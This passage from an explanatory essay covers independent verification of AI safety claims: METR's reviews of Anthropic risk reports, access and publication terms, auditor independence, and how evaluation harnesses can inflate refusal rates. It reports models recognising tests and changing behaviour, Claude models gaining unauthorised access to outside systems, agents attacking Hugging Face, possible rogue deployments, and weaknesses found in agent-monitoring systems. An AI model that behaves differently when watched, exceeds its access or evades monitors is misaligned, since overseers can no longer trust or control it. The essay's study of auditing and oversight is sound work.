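# Third-party verification of AI safety claims: code review, metric validation and ISO/IEC 42001 certification

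## What developers claim and what it means to verify it

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. In third-party verification, people who neither built nor buy the system, and who have no stake in the result, check those claims. The practice borrows from software security, financial auditing, and product testing and certification.

Take a typical claim: "the model refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests." A developer might print it in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release and describes its tests, behaviour and known risks. The number comes from an evaluation, which here simply means a test. Somebody writes a set of dangerous requests. A piece of software, the evaluation harness, sends them to the model and stores the answers. Then a grader decides whether each answer counts as a refusal. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule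 (a search for "I can't help", say) or another AI model with instructions. Before a stranger can rely on the 99.5%, all of this has to be true:

- The requests are really dangerous, and they resemble what people with bad intentions would type, including their tricks for getting round a refusal.
- The harness delivered the requests correctly and did not count crashes or empty answers as refusals.
- The grader can tell a refusal from an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the recipe.
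- The arithmetic is right, there were enough requests for the last half per cent to mean something, and the developer did not run the test five times and publish the best run.
- Customers get the same model that took the test, with the same filters around it.
- The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Developers already worry about the last condition. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thought this might happen more consistently than researchers believe.

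A reader of the system card can check almost none of this. Anyone can send a few harmful requests to the public product, but the developer keeps the test set, the code and the stored answers. Sometimes there is good reason to keep such material private. For example, nobody should post online a list of dangerous requests that got past the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

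### From principles to claims

The idea that developers should make claims outsiders can check owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by several dozen researchers. Brundage, Avin and colleagues complained that AI companies had adopted non-binding ethics principles and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company kept to them. They called for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They did not ask for certainty, and they distinguished this kind of verification from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof. Their ten recommendations covered institutions (audits, bounties for people who find flaws), software (audit trails) and hardware (precise measurement of computing power). The first recommendation asked only for a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits,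 which suggests how little auditing existed at the time. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified. OpenAI, which employed the first author, said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

In June 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits responded to a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. It argued that an audit must measure a system against verifiable claims about what the system should do in a defined context, and that narrow benchmarks are no substitute. It proposed borrowing a tool from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which is a written description of the conditions under which the system should behave properly.

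By that standard, "the model refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests" is barely a claim. It would become one if the developer wrote that a particular version of the model, with its production filters on, refused 1,990 of 2,000 requests from a named test set on chemical and biological weapons, in English, in single-message conversations, according to a named grader. A checker could show that statement to be false. It is also narrower, since it leaves out other languages and long conversations in which a user keeps pressing the model to comply. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether ten failures in 2,000 are acceptable. Trail of Bits wanted legislatures and regulators to decide how much risk society tolerates.

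### Four kinds of claim

Developers report measured figures, such as refusal rates. They also describe how a model behaves in use, state that they followed some process, and judge that a risk is low. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, and even a lot of evidence for one kind can be nearly useless for another.

To verify a measured figure, a checker needs the test items, the harness, the grader, the raw answers and the identity of the model version, and can then recompute the number. This is in principle the easiest kind of claim to verify, but outsiders may get only the number and an account of the method. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk of sabotage. Part of the argument rested on how much "effective compute", a measure that adjusts computing power for better algorithms,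 had grown between models. Anthropic shared its estimates and later some details of how it had made them, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR could not directly verify their accuracy.

Verifying a claim about how a model behaves in use requires records of what the model did and a search of those records that would have found the bad cases. For example, on 30 July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff noticed in August while gathering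 material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case of similar or worse severity.

These were tests, not customers' conversations, but the claim was still about what the models had done, and such claims can be wrong when the search behind them is incomplete. Three incidents had been found by July, but that was not the total, and a checker who went over the same search results would have confirmed the wrong number. The wider search is much better evidence, though a checker would still want to know how often Claude misses an incident when it reviews Claude.

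When a developer says that it followed a process, the evidence is records from the time and accounts from the people who did the work, preferably questioned separately. METR's pilot review used an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm. Some concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence of innocence. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A developer's answer can therefore be wrong even if nobody lied. METR also sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers.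 By the time it published, it had managed only one, which turned up no substantial inconsistency but gives limited support for a long list of assumptions.

A risk report sets out the argument needed to support a judgement that a risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, builds its case on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from eight numbered claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. A perfect refusal rate would be only a small part of such a case. A checker has to ask whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together cover the ways harm could occur.

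Outside verdicts on such judgements need careful reading too. Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, but the risk may still have been very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it doubted another judgement in the same section, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

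### The vocabulary of checking

Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, maintain a common vocabulary for this kind of work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), better known by its number, ISO/IEC 17000, defines its subject as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The something can be a product, a process or an organisation, and it can also be a claim. The standard sorts checkers by their interest in the result:

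| | Who belongs here | Name for its formal statement that the requirements are met |
|---|---|---|
| First party | The provider, its designers, owners, investors and promoters, and any outside firm that acts for the provider under its control | Declaration |
| Second party | Anyone with a user's interest: buyers, consumer groups, regulators protecting consumers | None |
| Third party | Anyone independent of the provider and without a user's interest | Certification, or accreditation where the object is itself a checking body |

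Belonging to a separate organization is therefore not enough to make an auditor a third party. A consultant who audits a developer's safety process under the developer's control is doing first-party work, and so is an investor. Anthropic likewise says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The classification of regulators is odder, and people in AI do not follow it closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts pre-release testing by British and American government institutes as third-party assessment, as most people in the field would.

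The same paper uses evaluation in its broadest sense, to mean any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Putting the 2,000 requests to the model is an evaluation. An audit, in the ISO sense, gathers information and judges it objectively against requirements fixed in advance. An evaluation can stop at reporting 99.5%, but auditors must also judge whether that figure meets the requirement. Assurance is the confidence a reader can take from the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of it, based on how much the auditors checked for themselves.

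Certification comes at the end of such work, when a third party states in writing that the object meets the requirements. For example, a certification body can certify a company's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. An authoritative body can in turn accredit the certification body, attesting that it is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation is a reason to trust the certificate, but the accreditation body has not examined the company's AI models. ISO/IEC adds that the assurance conveyed by a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

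One more distinction in the standard matters for AI, and people often ignore it. Verification confirms the truth of a claim about events that have already happened or results that somebody has already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. "The model refused 1,990 of 2,000 requests in June" is open to verification. "The model will refuse dangerous requests from the public" is, at best, open to validation, and a reader who sees the word "verified" next to the June figure will probably take it as a promise about the future. (Metric validation is a different thing again. It means checking that a safety figure is correctly calculated and measures the property it claims to measure.)

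### Checking the developer's case, or building another

An outsider can test the case a developer has made, or can set the question and gather the evidence independently. METR distinguished these two approaches in its own work when it published the 2025 pilot review. It explained that in a review of that kind, the developer presents evidence and arguments for METR to criticise, whereas in a holistic assessment METR builds its own case for risk or safety.

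The pilot review followed the structure of Anthropic's report, which named nine pathways by which a model might sabotage its developer or others and made three general claims about why Opus 4 was unlikely to manage it. For each major claim, METR graded whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether it agreed. It sorted its objections by severity and found none that were "critical", meaning serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The review improved the argument, but Anthropic had set its scope. For instance, the report did not aim to cover help for novices who want to make biological weapons, so METR's agreement does not apply to that risk.

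Some reviewers work even more closely from the developer's text. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they call the result "relatively lightweight".

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose its own question rather than starting from a developer's claim. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR ran its own evaluations and sorted the facts under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the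 agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's independence was limited because it still relied on the companies for much of its information, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to do both jobs and auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks the emphasis on verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anybody to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She thinks outsiders should mostly produce evidence, as scientists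 do, and publish as much of it as they can so that readers can judge for themselves.

Her objection is strongest against judgements of risk. In the pilot review, for example, Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR complained that the report never made clear how complex a task had to be. But METR also suggested stating the length of task on which the model would fail, which would have given a later checker something to test. The objection is much weaker against a refusal rate or a statement about training. Verifying a claim can also produce new evidence. METR asked about the chain of thought to confirm one line on a checklist, and learned a fact about Anthropic's training that had been missing from Anthropic's first answer.

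## What outside checkers may see and publish, and who pays them

METR learned about Anthropic's training because Anthropic had agreed to answer its questions. Few outside checkers have such an arrangement. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as the public, and a few had early or privileged access. Confidential contracts usually set the terms, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Much of a check's value depends on these terms, which determine what the checker may examine and publish. It also depends on whether the developer chose the checker and pays it.

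### Black box, grey box and white box

A checker with black-box access can send requests to a model and read the answers, which is enough to test a claim about how a product responds. For instance, a checker could write 2,000 new requests about chemical and biological weapons, send them to the public version of the model and see whether the refusal rate is close to the developer's 99.5%. If it isn't, either the claim is wrong or the developer's own test set was easier. The developer may close the checker's account, because somebody who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents to test a model looks like somebody who wants to make them. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours that would protect good-faith testers who follow established best practices.

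A checker with black-box access can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse a request or a separate filter blocked it first. The difference matters if somebody steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), since a thief has no reason to run the filter.

Grey-box access gives a checker some of what the public doesn't get, though definitions vary. It may include the raw chain of thought, a version of the model with its filters off, or internal documents. A checker can use a version with little or no refusal training to test a claim about ability, such as "this model cannot give a novice useful help with a pathogen". The public version is poor evidence for that claim, because a model that refuses every question might still be able to answer. The checker can also search the raw chain of thought for signs that the model detected a test.

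White-box access covers the model's weights and the computations inside it as it runs. The checker can train the model a little further to see whether this brings out an ability it had not shown, and can search its internal activity for signs that it treats tests differently from ordinary use. A checker would want this kind of access to test the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. However, methods for reading a model's internals are immature, so a search that finds nothing may have missed something.

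All three terms describe access to the model, but many safety claims are about something else. A checker with the full weights still couldn't tell whether anybody reads a monitoring system's alerts, or whether the developer trained its model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning. To find out, the checker needs code, records and people to question. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff.

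They also warn against judging a company by one of its parts. A developer has many models at any time, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that only employees use, or correctly find that the public interface is secure but miss that the company stores the weights somewhere less well protected.

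### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

| Level | Access | What the auditors do | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
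| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Assess risks across the company and rely less on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deep access to systems, computing hardware and governance | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more systems in more detail | Not yet feasible technically or organisationally; early pilots proposed |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's account independently | Rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible; pilots to come after those for AAL-3 |

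They count METR's 2025 pilot review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR noted that much of the evidence in its review was already in the public version of Anthropic's report. It supplemented that evidence with non-public material.

An audit at the lower levels can find honest mistakes, because they usually leave traces in material that the company is happy to hand over. Two documents may conflict, the code may count the wrong thing, or an engineer may remember the work differently. Once somebody points out the mistake, the company wants to fix it. METR's question about the chain of thought led to a correction in roughly this way. But if Anthropic had wanted to hide the training pressure, it could have repeated its first answer, and METR, having completed one staff interview, would have had little evidence to contradict it. METR acknowledged that its practices in the pilot would not be robust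 to a developer who tried to game the review.

To detect deception, auditors need evidence that the developer can't easily shape. Computing hardware may provide some, because a secret training run still occupies chips. Auditors who could account for all of a company's computing power would notice that some was missing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a gap might also mean the company has lost track of its own activities, which an auditor would want to know anyway. Governance records also help, because auditors can better judge how far to believe a document if they know who wrote it and what that person stood to gain.

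Developers have secrets to protect, and deep access makes leaks more likely. One proposal is to show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material that no outsider may read, although the auditors would then have to trust that system.

### What METR asked for and what Anthropic agreed to

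METR's terms have changed as it has gained experience. For its study of four companies in February and March 2026, METR let participants redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details that supported key claims were removed without notice. But the companies did not have to approve the report. METR sent them a draft for information a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing from them.

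METR asked for more on 14 October 2026, when it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The assessments themselves, which METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out, would cover three subjects:

- a developer's internal incidents, and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment;
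- whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anybody catching them;
- how far AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

Employees may be reluctant to contradict the company in front of a manager, so private interviews matter. Disclosing the limits on METR's investigation also matters, because readers otherwise can't tell which questions it settled and which it was never allowed to ask.

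Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced its new arrangements. Reuters's report on them, carried by the broadcaster CNA, cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. Another source said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

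Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. The older terms, under which METR staff wrote the review published on 20 October, make a useful comparison:

| Terms | Access | Anthropic's control over publication | Who has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older terms | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| First tier | Narrow investigations | Must approve publication | SecureBio |
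| Second tier | More information | No approval needed; can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | No evaluator named |
| Third tier | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute them publicly as long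 as it does not reveal the withheld information. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Some caution is understandable, since a detailed account of how a model could help with a biological weapon might be dangerous. But a right to approve the whole publication is much broader than a right to remove dangerous details, and a reader of a favourable first-tier review cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

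Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after the announcement, but Anthropic had engaged them before it, and they did not have the new access. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. This is reassuring about their review but weaker evidence about reviews in general, because when a company does use a veto, there may be no published review to disclose it.

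### What a redaction can remove

The new terms had their first big test on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and its review of the risk report's section on the subject. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. The AI commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said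 that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

Anthropic gave up its veto but still controlled most of what a sceptical reader would want to examine. The disclosure rule helps readers see which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check, and it exposes a company that redacts too freely to criticism. Cotra, who wants outsiders to publish evidence rather than verdicts, would presumably find the result unsatisfying, since METR published its verdict but had to withhold much of the evidence. But Anthropic's stated reason has some merit, because a detailed public account of how one company speeds up its research could help other companies do the same, which may increase the risk that METR was trying to measure.

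### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to host outside evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November his company signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The terms, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them, give each organisation a separate question:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would notice.
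- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model receives rewards for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

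Apollo's part comes closest to what this field usually means by verification, because it starts from four stated claims: that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected models, saved versions from different points in training, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour, and the researchers who can explain them. It will also have the tools and computing power to run its own tests.

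OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined. This keeps one employee's misunderstanding from being published as fact. However, an auditor most needs an employee's account when it contradicts the company and no document settles the matter, and the rule makes the account least useful in that case.

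OpenAI acknowledges that METR's part is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, though METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. thezvi complains that the assessors have no access to Slack, that OpenAI limits who they can talk to, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much more, and getting no good answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they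 tell an assessor.

OpenAI replies that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised the terms for such work. It also says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Nathan Calvin, another critic, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. His view seems fair, since a thorough review of one training run may teach people more than a superficial review of the whole company, provided that nobody presents it as a company-wide audit.

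### Why it matters who chooses and pays

In every arrangement so far, the developer has chosen the checker and can decline to invite that checker back. Even an honest checker who hopes for future access therefore has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions and report them honestly to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system. The trial covered 473 plants, of which 233 were assigned to the new system and the rest stayed under the existing one.

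The new system changed the auditors' incentives in four ways. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams remeasured a random sample of readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. An improbable number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

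Because the reforms came as a package, the trial cannot cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat measurement. It does show that the rules auditors work under can greatly change what they report. Parts of the package would carry over to AI fairly easily. Developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent body could use to assign and pay evaluators. Repeat measurement would be harder to carry over. A second team can measure the same chimney again, or recompute a refusal rate if the developer has kept the requests and answers, but it cannot remeasure a judgement such as "catastrophic risk is low" in the same way. Such judgements give a friendly evaluator the most room for leniency, and they are also the hardest for a second team to check.

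Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and two audit failures are relevant to AI auditing. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put more than the audit fee at risk. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for some of that time EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly about the money. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's own summary of its training records is similarly relying on the company being audited instead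 of checking the records directly.

METR has removed part of this conflict. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. METR's *Updates* records that the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's finances by cancelling a contract, but it can still obstruct METR's work by refusing the access needed to assess a company from the inside. Because developers decide whom to invite, experts quoted by Reuters worry about independence even when no fee is involved.

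Anthropic's own criteria rule out checkers that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, and METR takes no fee, but the developer still chooses the checker.

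### Six people, and who should qualify

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Krell expects the six researchers, who have an employee's access, to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, but their work gives little assurance about the rest. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. He does not mention that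 bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR's staff are there by invitation.

John Strand, who owns another security firm, told the same magazine that this was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. He and Krell disagree less than it seems. Small teams can find vulnerabilities. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had found several new ones in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in three weeks. Such findings are valid however small the team, but the reliability of a conclusion that there is no serious problem depends heavily on how much the team examined. METR therefore probably made better use of a small team by spending August to October on one question at Anthropic,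 the acceleration of research, than it would have by trying to audit everything. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

A larger team would help little without the right skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if customers or governments demanded accredited assessors. Her argument has to be judged with that interest in mind, but much of it holds up.

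Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a mild version of the concern in her example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, and thezvi thinks the work looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable for safety, but if Goodfire later assessed the same models for the public, it would be assessing improvements it had helped to make.

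Desai also says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. An accountant may be good at establishing whether a review meeting took place but less good at noticing that a model's harmless behaviour during a test was deceptive. A machine-learning researcher may have the opposite problem. Anthropic puts expertise first among its criteria for evaluators, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors bring in subcontractors or form consortia, since few organisations will have every skill.

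### Accrediting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialities. For example, an auditor might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biological risk. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analyses of how good audits and auditors are.

An "auditor of auditors" would sit above this arrangement. The authors model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. In principle, a developer would then gain little from choosing a lenient auditor, because that auditor could lose its accreditation.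 The authors also hope that a private body could revise its standards as fast as the industry changes, which government agencies find difficult.

This kind of oversight can come too late. Germany already had an audit supervisor when Wirecard collapsed in 2020, but the supervisor did not penalise EY, Wirecard's auditor, until 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and banned it from taking on certain new audits for two years. A supervisor that reviews only finished work may discover a bad audit after the damage is done, and in AI the damage could be harder to undo.

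The other difficulty is that nobody quite knows what the examination should contain. Cotra observes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. If an accreditation body wrote today's methods into its requirements, it could keep weak methods in use and shut out the researchers trying to replace them. It might also favour established assurance firms, which are used to meeting formal requirements, over small nonprofits that know more about the models.

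This is a good reason to go slowly on technical methods, but a much weaker reason to delay independence requirements. Even without a mature science of AI risk, an accreditation body can check who paid an auditor, whether the developer could have blocked the report, and whether the auditor did the tests it described. It can also refuse to accredit a firm that audits controls it designed.

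## Reviewing the code that produces a safety figure

Suppose a developer gives an outside reviewer everything it used to produce its refusal rate of 99.5%. The reviewer then has a few thousand lines of code and a great deal of text to read. Most of the mistakes worth looking for are mundane, such as a time limit that is too short or a setting that somebody forgot to change back, but even these can change the conclusion.

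### One request, from file to published score

Each request goes through about seven steps before it counts towards the 99.5%.

| Step | What the reviewer inspects | A mistake that would raise the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task file | The exact wording of the request, and any duplicates | A formatting error garbles the request, and the model replies that it cannot help |
| System prompt and settings | The instructions that the model receives before the request, the model version, the randomness setting | Testers tell the model to be cautious, but customers' copies have no such instruction |
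| Tools and scaffold (the software that lets a model work in several steps) | Which tools the model has, and whether they work | A search tool fails, so the model gives up on a task it had agreed to do |
| Retries and time limits | What the harness does after a crash or a slow answer | The harness stores a blank, which later counts as a refusal |
| Grader | Its rule or instructions, and the model behind it | The grader stops at the opening apology and misses the recipe |
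| Exclusions | Which requests staff dropped, when and why | Staff drop "unclear" requests after seeing the answers |
| Aggregation script | How the verdicts become a percentage | The script averages over topics, so ten easy requests on one topic weigh as much as 500 hard ones on another |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, documents most of these choices for a coding test called SWE-bench Verified. The test has 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a program and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if its repaired program passes a set of hidden tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains even small decisions. For example, Epoch deletes the project's later history from the test machine because a model could otherwise look up how the human programmers fixed the fault.

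Epoch also leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines. It calculated that this could inflate a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if a model solved all the other problems and would have failed these 16. Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller, because other runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. A reviewer of a refusal rate should ask for the same calculation. If a developer dropped 16 of its 2,000 requests, those 16 could include more failures than the ten it published.

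In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on how much text a model could use. When it retested the main models, their scores rose significantly. Epoch numbers its versions and by default shows only results from the new one, so readers are unlikely to mistake the upgrade for progress in AI. They could easily make that mistake if a developer changed its harness between two system cards without mentioning it.

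### Looking for an invented bug

Suppose the harness in the refusal test allows 60 seconds for each answer. If the model takes longer, the harness discards the unfinished text and stores a blank. The grader, itself a language model, has instructions to record a refusal if it finds no dangerous help, so it records the blank as a refusal.

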